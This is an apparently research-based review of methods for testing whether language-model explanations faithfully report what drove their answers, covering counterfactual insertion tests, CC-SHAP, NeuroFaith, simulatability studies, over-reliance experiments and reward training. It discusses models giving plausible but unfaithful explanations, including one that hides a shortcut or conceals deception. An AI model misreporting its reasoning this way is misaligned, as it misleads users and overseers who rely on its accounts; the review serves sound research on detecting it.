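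The trend with size is encouraging, but the researchers warn against extending it to cases where a model has a reason to hide how it decided. On ordinary common-sense tasks, the reasoning that people find most plausible may also give the most accurate labels. If so, a capable model trained to sound plausible will often describe its own reasoning correctly without special access to it. But if a model relied on a person's race or was trying to deceive its users, the plausible explanation would differ from the faithful one.

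The researchers suggest testing this with tasks in which a model can get the best score only by using information it has been told to ignore. Their study did not include such a task. The newest models they tested date from early 2025, so the study does not show whether the trend has continued in the much stronger models available now.

### What single-word insertions miss

These tests cover a small part of what can influence a label. The random insertions are single adjectives and adverbs, so the tests don't show whether an explanation would mention the effect of a noun, a number or "not". Many insertions are also odd, such as "A takeout person is in front of a brick wall", which passed the filter in the 2024 study. In the larger study, the researchers kept only the most natural 5% of insertions, after finding that the top 20% still included many unnatural ones.

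An insertion also has little effect when the text already contains a sufficient reason for the label. If a hypothesis says that nobody is awake, adding "asleep" will hardly change the probability of contradiction, even if the model responds strongly to each wording. Testing highlights by deleting one word at a time has the same problem.

A developer who suspects a particular shortcut can choose insertions to match it. For example, SNLI's neutral hypotheses often state a purpose, so the developer could add "to pay for college" to entailed hypotheses and see whether the explanations mention that phrase. Results from several insertions in the same pair are not independent, so the margin of error should be calculated by resampling whole pairs, as in the 75-model study.

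A more basic problem is that an explanation can mention a word without describing its role correctly. Suppose the hypothesis in the stick pair is "An adult is walking away", and the model labels it neutral. Inserting "empty-handed" changes the label to contradiction, because the model associates that word with contradictions. If the model then explains that someone holding a stick is not empty-handed, the explanation passes the test because it mentions the inserted word, even though the model never used the stick to choose the label.

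The test in effect treats the sentence as a highlight, because it checks whether one input word is present and does not assess the argument that connects the word to the label. A list of influential words with no argument would score very well, which is a risk if developers train models on these scores. An explanation that called the inserted word irrelevant would also count as mentioning it. Early results from the 75-model study suggested that using language models to judge mentions more intelligently would introduce other errors.

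### Faithfulness or self-consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that all of these methods measure self-consistency, not faithfulness, because they compare a model's outputs with each other. A model could produce its labels and explanations by separate internal processes that happen to agree, and the explanations would then look faithful without describing how it chose the labels.

Siegel and colleagues reply that changing the input does reveal something about the model's reasoning. If adding "greyish" changes the label probabilities, the decision depends on that word in that context, whatever happens inside the model. An explanation can report this dependence or omit it. They add that looking inside a model does not guarantee a better test, since a method for finding what a model "knows" from its internal states often picked up unrelated features.

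Both sides have a point, because failing the test is much stronger evidence than passing it. The "greyish" explanation omits something that demonstrably affected the label, and showing this requires no theory of the model's internals. The "empty-handed" example shows why a pass is weaker evidence, and Atanasova and colleagues likewise warn that a model with a perfect score could still write unfaithful explanations.

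Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure called CC-SHAP, which compares the input words that contribute to the label with those that contribute to the explanation:

1. Calculate a Shapley score φⱼ for each input word j, using the probability of the predicted label as the output.
2. Divide each score by the sum of their absolute values, φⱼ / Σ|φᵢ|, to get the word's share of the total.
3. Do the same for every word of the explanation, and average the shares.
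4. Calculate the cosine similarity between the shares for the label, a, and those for the explanation, b.

CC-SHAP = Σ aⱼbⱼ / √(Σ aⱼ² · Σ bⱼ²)

CC-SHAP lies between −1 and 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "holds", "stick" and "empty-handed" have shares of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90 for the label, and 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30 for the explanation. CC-SHAP is then about 0.58. If the shares were the same for both, it would be 1.

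CC-SHAP can expose a shortcut that the counterfactual test would miss, and it needs no insertions. But it does not consider what the explanation states. A false sentence about "empty-handed" could score well if the words that influenced the label also influenced the explanation. It also takes about four minutes per example. Parcalabescu and Frank accept that CC-SHAP, too, measures self-consistency, though they consider it a step closer to faithfulness.

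The comparison of CC-SHAP with existing tests covered 11 models and used 100 examples from each dataset. The table gives the e-SNLI results for four of the models to show how much results varied. The biasing test adds a hint, such as a suggested answer, and a model fails if the hint changes its answer but its reasoning does not mention the hint. The truncation test cuts the reasoning short. Every column except CC-SHAP gives the share of examples that passed.

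| Model | Label accuracy | Counterfactual | Biasing | Truncation | Rewording | CC-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 23% | 65% | 1% | 53% | 47% | −0.11 |
| Mistral 7B chat | 54% | 60% | 47% | 32% | 59% | 0.18 |
| Falcon 7B | 25% | 12% | 1% | 1% | 99% | 0.07 |
| GPT-2 | 37% | 58% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0.05 |

Llama 2 7B had the best counterfactual score of all 11 models but the worst CC-SHAP score for explanations written after the label. GPT-2 hardly ever changes its answer, which counts as a failure when a test removes the reasoning and as a pass when a test rewords the reasoning or adds a hint. This is why it has scores of both 0% and 100%.

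The accuracy column suggests another reason for caution. Guessing would give 33%, so several of these models could barely do the task, if at all, and there may have been no sensible reasoning to report. This may also be why Parcalabescu and Frank found no relationship between size and self-consistency, while the 75-model study found a clear one. Parcalabescu and Frank did not rule out a relationship, and they had far fewer models and examples.

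### Evidence from a separate classifier

Finding the important words with a different, simpler model takes less compute. In *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, Patil (2025) trained linear classifiers, which give every word a weight for each label, and compared the words with the strongest weights with explanations by the language model DeepSeek-R1. The tasks were classifying news, film reviews and descriptions of entities.

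When DeepSeek labeled news articles correctly, its explanations mentioned 53% of the strongest words supporting the classifier's label and 15% of those against it. When DeepSeek labeled them incorrectly, the figures were 47% and 25%. The same pattern appeared on the other two datasets.

The scoring method may explain part of this pattern. As Patil describes it, a word counts as supporting or contradicting evidence according to the label the classifier chose. If the classifier is right and DeepSeek is wrong, a faithful explanation of DeepSeek's reasons would score badly, because it would cite words that favour the wrong label and those count as contradicting evidence.

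Patil states that the method measures agreement with outside evidence, not faithfulness to DeepSeek's own reasoning. For NLI, such a classifier may be more useful for choosing what to test. One trained on hypotheses alone would list words that make a shortcut possible, and a developer could then insert those words into other pairs.

### Looking inside the model

Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, argue that a test of faithfulness has to examine what the model represents internally while it chooses its answer. Their method has three steps:

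1. A second language model lists the concepts that the explanation presents as important.
2. An interpretability tool checks whether each concept is present in the model's internal states, or whether it affects the answer.
3. The score is the share of the listed concepts that pass this check.

One of their tasks uses questions that need an intermediate fact. To name the country of the director of the film *Persona*, a model would normally identify Ingmar Bergman and then Sweden. If the explanation mentions Bergman, the researchers use a tool that turns the model's internal states into words and check whether "Bergman" appears where the model processes "Persona".

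For questions the models answered correctly, this check supported 48% of explanations from the smallest Gemma 2 model, 61% from the middle one and 69% from the largest. The models answered only 7% to 22% of the questions correctly, so these figures cover a minority of cases.

Finding Bergman shows that the model represented him in some sense, but not that the answer depended on him. For classification, Bhan and colleagues used a stronger check. They averaged the difference between the model's internal states for texts with and without a concept, subtracted it from the internal states as the model processed a text, and measured how the probability of the model's label changed. On news articles that the Gemma 2 models labelled correctly, the faithfulness scores were 55%, 96% and 74% from the smallest model to the largest, so they did not rise steadily with size.

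The choice between these checks would matter for NLI, which was not one of their tasks. A model that labels the stick pair by "empty-handed" alone may still represent that the adult's hands are in use, because it has processed the premise. An explanation about hands would then pass a check for whether the concept is present, but it should fail a check that removes the concept, since the label would stay the same.

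NeuroFaith tests whether the concepts in an explanation mattered to the decision, but it can miss influences that the explanation leaves out. If a model used both the stick and a shortcut, an explanation that mentioned only the stick could get a perfect NeuroFaith score. The counterfactual test complements NeuroFaith by looking for these missing influences. NeuroFaith's removal check also needs a prepared list of concepts with labelled examples, which would be hard to write for NLI because almost any everyday fact can matter.

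### Recent results on compressed models

Many developers run compressed models, which store each number in fewer bits to save memory and time. Wang and colleagues used the biasing test and CC-SHAP to check whether compression makes explanations less faithful. They asked the models to think step by step before answering, so the explanations are chains of reasoning rather than single sentences written after a label. The ranges below cover four or five compressed versions of each model on e-SNLI.

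| Model | Biasing test, original | Biasing test, compressed | CC-SHAP, original | CC-SHAP, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 90.2% | 85.0–91.2% | 0.84 | 0.82–0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 90.0% | 41.8–93.0% | 0.82 | 0.79–0.90 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 93.0% | 90.6–93.8% | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.6% | 95.4–96.4% | 0.88 | 0.87–0.88 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.6% | 42.4–56.6% | 0.74 | 0.65–0.78 |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.0% | 77.0–88.6% | 0.74 | 0.28–0.63 |

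Compression usually made little difference. Across all the datasets, scores fell by an average of 3.4% on the biasing test and 0.05 on CC-SHAP. Some versions did much worse, and neither model size nor compression method reliably predicted which, so Wang and colleagues advise developers to test the exact version they plan to use.

The original models have CC-SHAP scores between 0.74 and 0.88, while Parcalabescu and Frank found none above 0.18 on e-SNLI. The newer models may be more consistent, but a difference this large could also come from the prompts or the way each team ran the calculation, so comparing scores across papers would be unwise.

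The two tests also give conflicting results for individual models. A 4-bit version of Qwen2.5 14B fell from 90.0% to 41.8% on the biasing test. It did about as badly on the other two datasets, which suggests the problem is in that version and not specific to NLI. Yet its CC-SHAP score on e-SNLI rose from 0.82 to 0.90, so a developer who ran only CC-SHAP would have chosen it as the most faithful version.

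## Testing whether the explanation helps people

A correct and faithful explanation is still of little use if its readers do no better with it than without it. To measure usefulness, researchers give readers a task and compare the results with and without explanations. Most studies use one of these tasks:

| Task | What the reader sees | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the model's label for the same pair | The pair and the explanation | The pair alone |
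| Predict its label for a changed pair | The original pair, its label, the explanation and the changed pair | The same without the explanation |
| Decide whether to accept its label | The pair, the label and the explanation | The pair and the label |

The two prediction tasks measure simulatability. They need a baseline because readers can guess many labels without explanations. Suppose readers correctly predict the model's labels for 80 of 100 pairs from the pairs alone, and for 95 when they also see explanations. The explanations improved accuracy by 15 percentage points.

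For changed pairs, suppose accuracy rises from 70% to 76%. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide such a gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without) = 0.06 / 0.30 = 0.20

The explanations therefore removed a fifth of the errors. A negative result would mean that they misled readers.

Changing the pair can expose a shortcut. The model in the stick example labels the pair a contradiction because of "empty-handed" alone, but its explanation is that someone holding a stick is not empty-handed. A reader given that explanation would correctly predict "contradiction" for the original pair without learning about the shortcut. If the premise becomes "An adult is walking away with nothing in their hands", the reader will expect entailment, but the model will still answer "contradiction".

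The third task needs wrong labels as well as right ones. Suppose a model labels 80 of 100 pairs correctly, and readers respond like this:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels accepted | 60 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong labels accepted | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Right decisions | 70 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

The explanations seem to help by ten points, but someone who accepted every label without reading anything would also make 80 right decisions. Readers also accepted 80% of the wrong labels, up from 50%. Accepting a system's wrong answers is called over-reliance. According to Sun, a useful explanation can improve either the accuracy of people's decisions or how well they judge when to rely on a model, so a tester should report how often people accept right labels and how often they accept wrong ones.

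### Explanations that give away the label

An explanation can give away the label by itself, a problem called label leakage. For example, "Someone holding a stick is not empty-handed" suggests a contradiction even to a person who has never seen the pair. Most e-SNLI explanations are like this, which is why a classifier could recover 96.83% of the labels from the explanations alone. Readers in the same-pair task can therefore score very well without learning anything about the model.

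Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, do not consider leakage a fault, since a good reason for a label usually points to that label. They want to separate its effect from the effect of the explanation's content. Their method uses the language model T5-Base in place of a human reader:

1. Train T5-Base to predict the model's labels from pairs and explanations, randomly hiding one or the other so that it learns to use each alone.
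2. For each test pair, have it predict the label from the pair and explanation together, from the pair alone, and from the explanation alone.
3. Put the pair in the leaking group if the explanation alone gave the right prediction, and in the non-leaking group if it did not.
4. In each group, subtract the accuracy with the pair alone from the accuracy with both.
5. Average the two differences, giving the groups equal weight.

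With k = 1 for the leaking group, k = 0 for the other and nₖ for the number of pairs in a group, the leakage-adjusted simulatability score (LAS) is:

LASₖ = (1/nₖ) Σ [correct(pair, explanation) − correct(pair)]

LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

Here "correct" is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one. An invented example with 100 pairs shows the effect of the adjustment:

| Group | Pairs | Right from the pair alone | Right with the explanation | Difference |
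|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 90 | 81 | 90 | +10 points |
| Non-leaking | 10 | 6 | 5 | −10 points |

Overall accuracy rises from 87% to 95%, but the adjusted score is zero.

Hase and colleagues applied the score to human explanations from e-SNLI and to explanations from four versions of T5-Base, with the same designs as in the counterfactual test. In the row for people, the simulator predicted the human label. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

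| Who wrote the explanation | LAS, in points | Simulator accuracy with the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 ± 2.0 | 98.36% |
| One network, without the label | −15.8 ± 1.8 | 93.72% |
| One network, for a label | 4.3 ± 4.1 | 99.97% |
| Two networks, without the label | 0.6 ± 0.9 | 93.87% |
| Two networks, for a label | 6.7 ± 4.5 | 99.84% |

Explanations written for a label scored higher than those written without one. The second row's score is very low because explanations in the non-leaking group tended to lead the simulator to a wrong label.

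The equal weighting probably causes the wide margins. By the simulator's estimate, about 97% of the human explanations leak, so the remaining 3% determine half the score, and each counts about 32 times as much as a leaking one.

T5 is also an imperfect substitute for a person. Hase, Zhang and Xie predicted labels in its place for 600 explanations from e-SNLI and CoS-E, the dataset of common-sense questions. Their results matched T5's 78% of the time on whether an explanation leaked the label, and 59% of the time on whether it helped, misled or made no difference. Of the 159 explanations that helped T5, 104 made no difference to the human simulators, who could often predict the label without them.

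Crowd workers' ratings did not follow the adjusted score either, but were higher for explanations that leaked the label. On a five-point scale, e-SNLI explanations averaged 3.21 with leakage and 3.02 without it. A developer who asks people to rate explanations may therefore be measuring how clearly each one reveals its label.

### People predicting a classifier

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, avoided leakage by testing people on different inputs from the ones explained. They recruited 32 students with some training in computer science or statistics. The two tasks were to judge whether a film review was positive and whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, based on census records.

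In one version, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted the model's output for new inputs. They repeated the predictions after studying the same 16 examples with explanations. In the other version, they predicted the model's output for an edited input, before and after seeing an explanation of the original. The model was right on half of the inputs, so students could not do well by simply giving the correct answer each time.

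The students saw one of five kinds of explanation. Their accuracy without explanations was 62.7% on reviews and 70.7% on census records, and it changed by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Explanation | Reviews | Census records |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| A similar example the model had learned from | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| A series of edits that changes the prediction | −1.9 | +5.3 |
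| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 |

Only the LIME result on census records was statistically significant (p = 0.014). When Hase and Bansal instead grouped the results by type of test, similar examples improved people's predictions of the output for edited inputs by 9.5 points (p = 0.032). These two positive results came from 20 overlapping comparisons, so either could be due to chance. But the margins of error were around ten points, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

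The students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". Higher ratings did not predict better performance. For reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Hase and Bansal stress that ratings and performance could still be related, but this result gives developers no reason to replace a test with ratings.

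In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), Arora, Pruthi and colleagues gave people more chances to learn. Each of their 173 crowd workers spent about 90 minutes with a model that separates real hotel reviews from fake ones. For each review, a worker guessed the model's label and then edited the text to make the model less confident. During training, the workers saw highlights that updated as they typed.

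Highlights still did not improve prediction. For a classifier based on BERT, workers guessed 57.1% of its labels correctly without highlights, 56.4% with LIME and 56.6% with integrated gradients. People do misjudge the importance of highlighted words, but these workers looked at them, since the top fifth of the words received about a third to a half of the edits.

The editing task showed a difference that the guesses did not. Arora and colleagues trained a simple word-counting model to imitate BERT, then showed one group the 20 words most strongly associated with each label in that model, along with the model's highlights. When this group later edited reviews without help, they changed BERT's label 31.6% of the time, compared with 12.4% for people who had never seen explanations. LIME and integrated gradients did not clearly improve the results.

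This suggests that people learn more from a list of a model's general habits than from highlights on individual inputs. For an NLI model, a similar list might show that "nobody" and "sleeping" make it more likely to predict contradiction. But neither study used NLI or tested explanation sentences.

### Predicting answers to related questions

A sentence can state a general rule, which a reader can apply to other inputs. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, tested whether models follow the rules they state. In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is also hard to find there, but it said that pork belly is not hard to find.

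Language models wrote ten related questions for each explanation of a yes-or-no answer. Three crowd workers then judged whether the original question, answer and explanation together entailed an answer to each new question. This is a kind of NLI, with the explanation as part of the premise. Chen and colleagues dropped the questions for which no answer was entailed. Precision is the share of the remaining questions that the model answered as people expected.

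| Model | Explanation first | Answer first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 77.3% | 76.8% |
| GPT-4 | 81.1% | 83.9% |

Writing the explanation first made no clear difference. On a second task, choosing the better of two replies to a post, precision was 85% to 93%, but GPT-4 rather than people made the predictions.

Precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found the explanations (0.012, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Raters' plausibility judgements correlated with each other at 0.388, so noise in those ratings cannot explain the result. Training a model to write explanations that people find plausible may not make its behaviour easier to predict.

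The study did not measure how well people predict the model's answers without explanations, so a precision of 80% does not show how much the explanations helped. People who already knew that pork is uncommon in Morocco might have made the same predictions without one. When people thought an explanation settled a related question, the model's answer differed from their prediction about one time in five.

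Mayne and colleagues added the missing baseline and tested 18 newer models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. They turned records from seven datasets into short descriptions, mostly about a patient, an employee or a customer, and asked each model a yes-or-no question, such as whether the patient had heart disease. One dataset consisted of moral dilemmas. The changed inputs came from the same datasets and differed from the originals in at most two details, such as the patient's age.

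Explanations made predictions more accurate for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The normalised gain was 11.0% to 36.5%, so for the best models explanations removed about a third of the errors. But five language models, not people, made the predictions, and none of the tasks was NLI.

Much of the benefit did not depend on which model wrote the explanation. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a different model that had given the same answer:

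| Model family | Normalised gain, own explanation | Normalised gain, another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations did better than other models' explanations in every family, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some special knowledge of how they decide. But the other models' explanations produced about 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of the benefit could come from good reasons that any capable model would give. The explanations are still accurate if the models used those reasons, but this experiment cannot confirm that they did.

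The averages also don't show that all five predictors were wrong for 5% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve.

These positive results are compatible with the earlier studies with people. Most of the gains were too small for Hase and Bansal's study to detect reliably, whereas Mayne and colleagues had 7,000 cases for each model. Mayne and colleagues' predictors also read full sentences, did not get tired and did not have to remember earlier examples. It is still unknown whether people would gain as much.

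### Persuasive explanations and over-reliance

Users of a fact-checking system need to know whether to believe its output. They rarely need to predict it, because they can see it. Deciding whether evidence supports a claim is much like NLI, with the evidence as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. Support roughly corresponds to entailment, refutation to contradiction, and neither to neutral. But real evidence is longer than a caption, may conflict with other evidence and may be false, whereas an NLI system takes the premise as given.

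In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people judge a language model's verdicts on eight claims. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The model judged this false, and its explanation cited evidence that a windmill on a good site could generate that much energy in three years or less.

Some participants saw reasons for the verdict, others saw reasons for the model's level of certainty, and a control group saw only the model's verdict and its certainty as a percentage. Everyone could open two evidence documents on the same screen. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research, with five minutes for each claim. Half of the verdicts were wrong.

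| | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the certainty | No reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used correct verdicts | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Right decisions | 68.3% | 69.6% | 68.7% |
| Usefulness rating, out of 7 | 5.12 | 4.98 | 4.70 |
| Opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The row for right decisions is calculated from the two rows above it, counting "do more research" as right when the verdict was wrong. Explanations made almost no difference to how often people decided correctly. People still rated the reasons for the verdict as significantly more useful than no reasons, so here too, higher ratings did not mean better performance.

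People who saw explanations were less likely to open all the evidence, yet their decisions were about as good as those of people who opened more of it. The explanations may have saved them some reading, although Warren and colleagues do not report how long each group took.

The study found no significant increase in over-reliance. The use of wrong verdicts rose from 35.5% to 39.5%, which could be chance or a small real effect, because the sample was only large enough to detect a medium-sized effect.

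Earlier fact-checking studies were less reassuring. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) compared explanations by language models with retrieved passages and found that people relied too much on explanations that were convincing but wrong. Warren and colleagues suggest that their explanations did less harm because they pointed to specific evidence, which made mistakes easier to spot. One participant wrote that reading the explanations sometimes revealed "errors in the AI's logic."

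Easy access to the evidence probably mattered too. Warren and colleagues report that in earlier studies that only linked to sources, people followed the links 10% to 28% of the time. A system that shows a claim, a label and a fluent explanation but puts the evidence behind a link may therefore produce more over-reliance than this experiment did.

A reader can see the whole premise of an ordinary NLI pair and check it in seconds. The danger is probably greater when the premise is a long contract or medical record. To test for it, a developer should include wrong labels, each with the best argument a model can write for it.

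### Few direct comparisons on NLI

Few studies directly compare how well highlights and sentences help people on NLI. The comparisons by Perez and colleagues and by Zhu and Rudzicz gave the explanations to neural networks, not people.

Feldhus, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested both forms of explanation with people in *INTERROLANG*, but on hate speech, question answering and types of remark in a conversation rather than natural language inference. Users asked a chatbot about a classifier and rated its replies. The users found 62.5% of the explanation sentences helpful, compared with 42.3% of the replies listing important words.

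In a second study, people guessed the classifier's hidden label from the chatbot's replies. They were very accurate with both sentences and important words. However, a language model wrote the sentences after seeing the classifier's label. For one offensive post, the explanation was that it contained several insults about a person's body, which reveals the label. The high accuracy is therefore weak evidence that people understood how the classifier worked.

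A better comparison on NLI would randomly assign people to see no explanation, highlights or a sentence, and have them predict the model's labels for changed versions of the sentence pairs. Half of the changes should alter the model's label, so that people can't do well by always repeating the original label. The study would need about 1,250 independent predictions per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 75%. In practice it would need more, because each person would make several predictions and these wouldn't be fully independent.

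### Usefulness to another model

Adding explanations to the examples in a language model's prompt can also help the model, but on e-SNLI, Dhaini and colleagues found almost no benefit over examples with labels alone.

They also tested whether a model's own explanations helped more when they were more faithful. They measured faithfulness in two ways. For the first, they edited an explanation to support a different label, gave it to the model and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. The second was the average of three checks, including whether the model could answer questions using the explanation.

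Choosing the most faithful explanations instead of random ones raised accuracy on e-SNLI by only 0.2 or 0.5 points, depending on the faithfulness measure. Choosing the least faithful ones raised it by 2.4 points under one measure and lowered it by 3.6 under the other. Across all the datasets, the two measures disagreed about roughly half of the explanations.

These results are weak evidence about whether faithfulness is useful in general. The model had originally mislabeled the examples, and Dhaini and colleagues had it explain the correct label instead of its own. The explanations therefore could not describe how the model had reached its original answer. Choosing different explanations also meant choosing different sentence pairs, which could have affected accuracy by itself.

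## Making generated explanations more faithful

Researchers have tried to make generated explanations more faithful either by showing the model that writes them which words affected the label, or by training it to report those words itself.

### Turning importance scores into sentences

The simplest method is to put the top-scoring words from a highlight into a template. For the model that labels the stick pair a contradiction because of "empty-handed" alone, the sentence might be "The word 'empty-handed' mattered most to this label." The sentence is faithful if the importance scores are, but it adds no information beyond the highlight.

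*Saliency Map Verbalization* (2022) compares two ways to put the scores into words, filling in templates and instructing a language model. A language model can write a more natural sentence and suggest why a word mattered, but any reason it adds is a guess because the scores contain no reasons. For example, if "empty-handed" has a high score, the language model could write that someone holding a stick is not empty-handed, which would hide the shortcut.

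### Building highlights into the writing model

G-TEx, a method by Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework*, feeds the highlights into the network that writes the sentence:

1. Train a language model, T5 or BART, to predict labels only.
2. Extract highlights from its attention weights, as single words, word pairs or span pairs. For words and word pairs, keep the top 30%.
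3. Build a graph in which every word of the input is a point and lines connect the highlighted words.
4. Add a layer that reads this graph to a language model of the same type, three quarters of the way up the part that processes the input.
5. Train the combined network to write the label and the explanation, with human explanations as the targets.

The new layer updates the list of numbers h that represents each word v. In the main version, it combines the word's own numbers with the average of its neighbours' numbers:

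new hᵥ = σ(W · [hᵥ, average of h over the neighbours of v])

W contains the network's learned weights, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. In the stick pair, a line between "stick" and "empty-handed" would mix information about each word into the other before the network generates any text.

Yuan and colleagues ran the counterfactual test on e-SNLI with 16 random adjectives per pair. They also tried a simpler method, which adds a list of the important words to the input. These are the results for T5-large, with the faithfulness figures averaged over five training runs:

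| Added to the pair | Pairs with a label change where an inserted word went unmentioned | The same failures as a share of all pairs | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.7% | 17.7% | 84.5% |
| List of words | 43.6% | 14.7% | 86.2% |
| List of word pairs | 54.4% | 20.6% | 86.0% |
| List of span pairs | 42.9% | 13.2% | 88.9% |
| Graph of words | 33.8% | 11.1% | 89.8% |
| Graph of word pairs | 34.3% | 11.0% | 89.9% |
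| Graph of span pairs | 33.3% | 10.1% | 90.0% |

The graph clearly helped, and the form of highlight made little difference. However, part of the improvement in the third column came from steadier labels rather than from the explanations. Dividing that column by the second shows that insertions changed the label for about 37% of pairs without the graph and 30% with the graph of span pairs. This difference accounts for roughly two of the 7.6 points.

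The model without highlights may also have been a weak baseline. Its label accuracy was 84.5%, whereas GPT-2 trained on e-SNLI reached 89.7% in an earlier study.

The original counterfactual test doesn't penalise explanations for mentioning unimportant words, so repetitive explanations could have produced the same gain. Human ratings provide some evidence against this. Three PhD students rated 100 explanations from each model on a scale from 1 to 7, using a slightly different version of the graph layer. Scores for avoiding redundancy were 5.86 without the graph and 5.80 to 5.95 with it. Scores for overall quality were also similar, at 6.28 without the graph and 6.06 to 6.37 with it, though the raters agreed only weakly on these. G-TEx seems to have made the explanations mention more of the influential words without making them noticeably better or worse to read.

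The graph helped much less on common-sense tasks. On ComVE, T5's explanations left out an influential word for about nine in ten of the pairs whose label changed, with or without the graph. On ECQA, every version of BART failed the test on every question whose label changed.

### What the sentence inherits from the highlights

A sentence generated from highlights can be no more faithful than the highlights themselves. If attention marks "holds" and "stick" when the model used only "empty-handed", G-TEx will steer the explanation towards the wrong words. The reader would then have an unfaithful explanation that seems to be supported by the model's internals.

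Accurate highlights would not make the generated explanations faithful, because the network is trained to reproduce human explanations. Even if the graph correctly highlights "empty-handed", the network may still generate the usual sentence about sticks and hands.

The highlights in G-TEx also describe the wrong model, because they come from the network that predicts only labels, while the finished system chooses its label with a different network after reading the graph. The two networks may often choose labels in the same way, but Yuan and colleagues did not test this.

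Sun encountered similar problems with CLUE, a method for explaining why a fact-checking model is uncertain. CLUE extracts links between a claim and the evidence, then either lists them in the prompt or increases the model's attention to them as the model writes the explanation. Neither version requires retraining. The explanations were incomplete when the extracted links were incomplete. Increasing attention made the explanations more faithful, but people found those from the prompt version more helpful. Sun suggests that the extracted fragments leave out context that readers need.

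### Rewarding a model for reporting what mattered

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, turned the counterfactual test into a training signal. Their method works like this:

1. Insert a word into a pair, as in the counterfactual test. The word counts as influential if the label changes.
2. Give the model the altered pair with its new label, and have it write 16 explanations.
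3. Give an explanation a reward of 1 if it mentions an influential word or omits one that had no influence. Otherwise, give it 0.
4. Adjust the model so that explanations with above-average rewards become more likely.

In one e-SNLI pair, the premise is "A white bike is tied to a street sign" and the hypothesis is that the bike is tied to a sign. Qwen3-8B labelled this an entailment. The insertion made the hypothesis "the bike is robustly tied to a sign". There are four possible outcomes:

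| Label after the insertion | Explanation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | The premise doesn't say that the bike is robustly tied. | 1 |
| Changed | The premise only says that the bike is tied. | 0 |
| Not changed | A bike tied to a street sign is robustly tied to a sign. | 0 |
| Not changed | A street sign is a sign. | 1 |

The first row is close to what happened, and the others are invented. Qwen changed its answer to "no", which stood for contradiction, and its explanation mentioned "robustly". The correct label for the altered pair is neutral, and the explanation supports neutral. The explanation still earned the full reward, because the reward doesn't depend on the correct label or on whether the explanation supports the model's own label.

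Step 4 uses GRPO, a common method for training language models with rewards. It compares each reward r with the others for the same pair:

advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If four of the 16 explanations mention "robustly" after a label change, the average reward is 0.25. Those four have an advantage of about 1.7, so they become more likely, while the other twelve have an advantage of about −0.6. If all 16 mention the word, or none do, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that pair.

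Cheah and colleagues made half of the training insertions influential. Let t be the share of influential words that the explanations mention, and f the share of the others. The average reward is then:

½t + ½(1 − f) = ½ + ½(t − f)

A model that mentions everything or nothing scores only ½, so to do better it has to mention influential words at a higher rate than other words. Without this balance, a model that never mentioned any insertions would score 0.9 if only a tenth of them were influential.

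### Results of the reward training

Cheah and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on e-SNLI and Social IQA, a set of questions about social situations. They trained separate versions on inserted words and on hints that suggest a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is C." The scores below are phi-CCT, the correlation between whether an insertion changed the label and whether the explanation mentions the insertion. The unseen tasks are ComVE and StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions.

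| Model | Insertions | Trained tasks, before | Trained tasks, after | Unseen tasks, before | Unseen tasks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Words | 0.048 | 0.536 | −0.073 | 0.070 |
| Qwen | Words | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.069 | 0.093 |
| Llama | Hints | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.012 | 0.246 |
| Qwen | Hints | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.048 | 0.691 |

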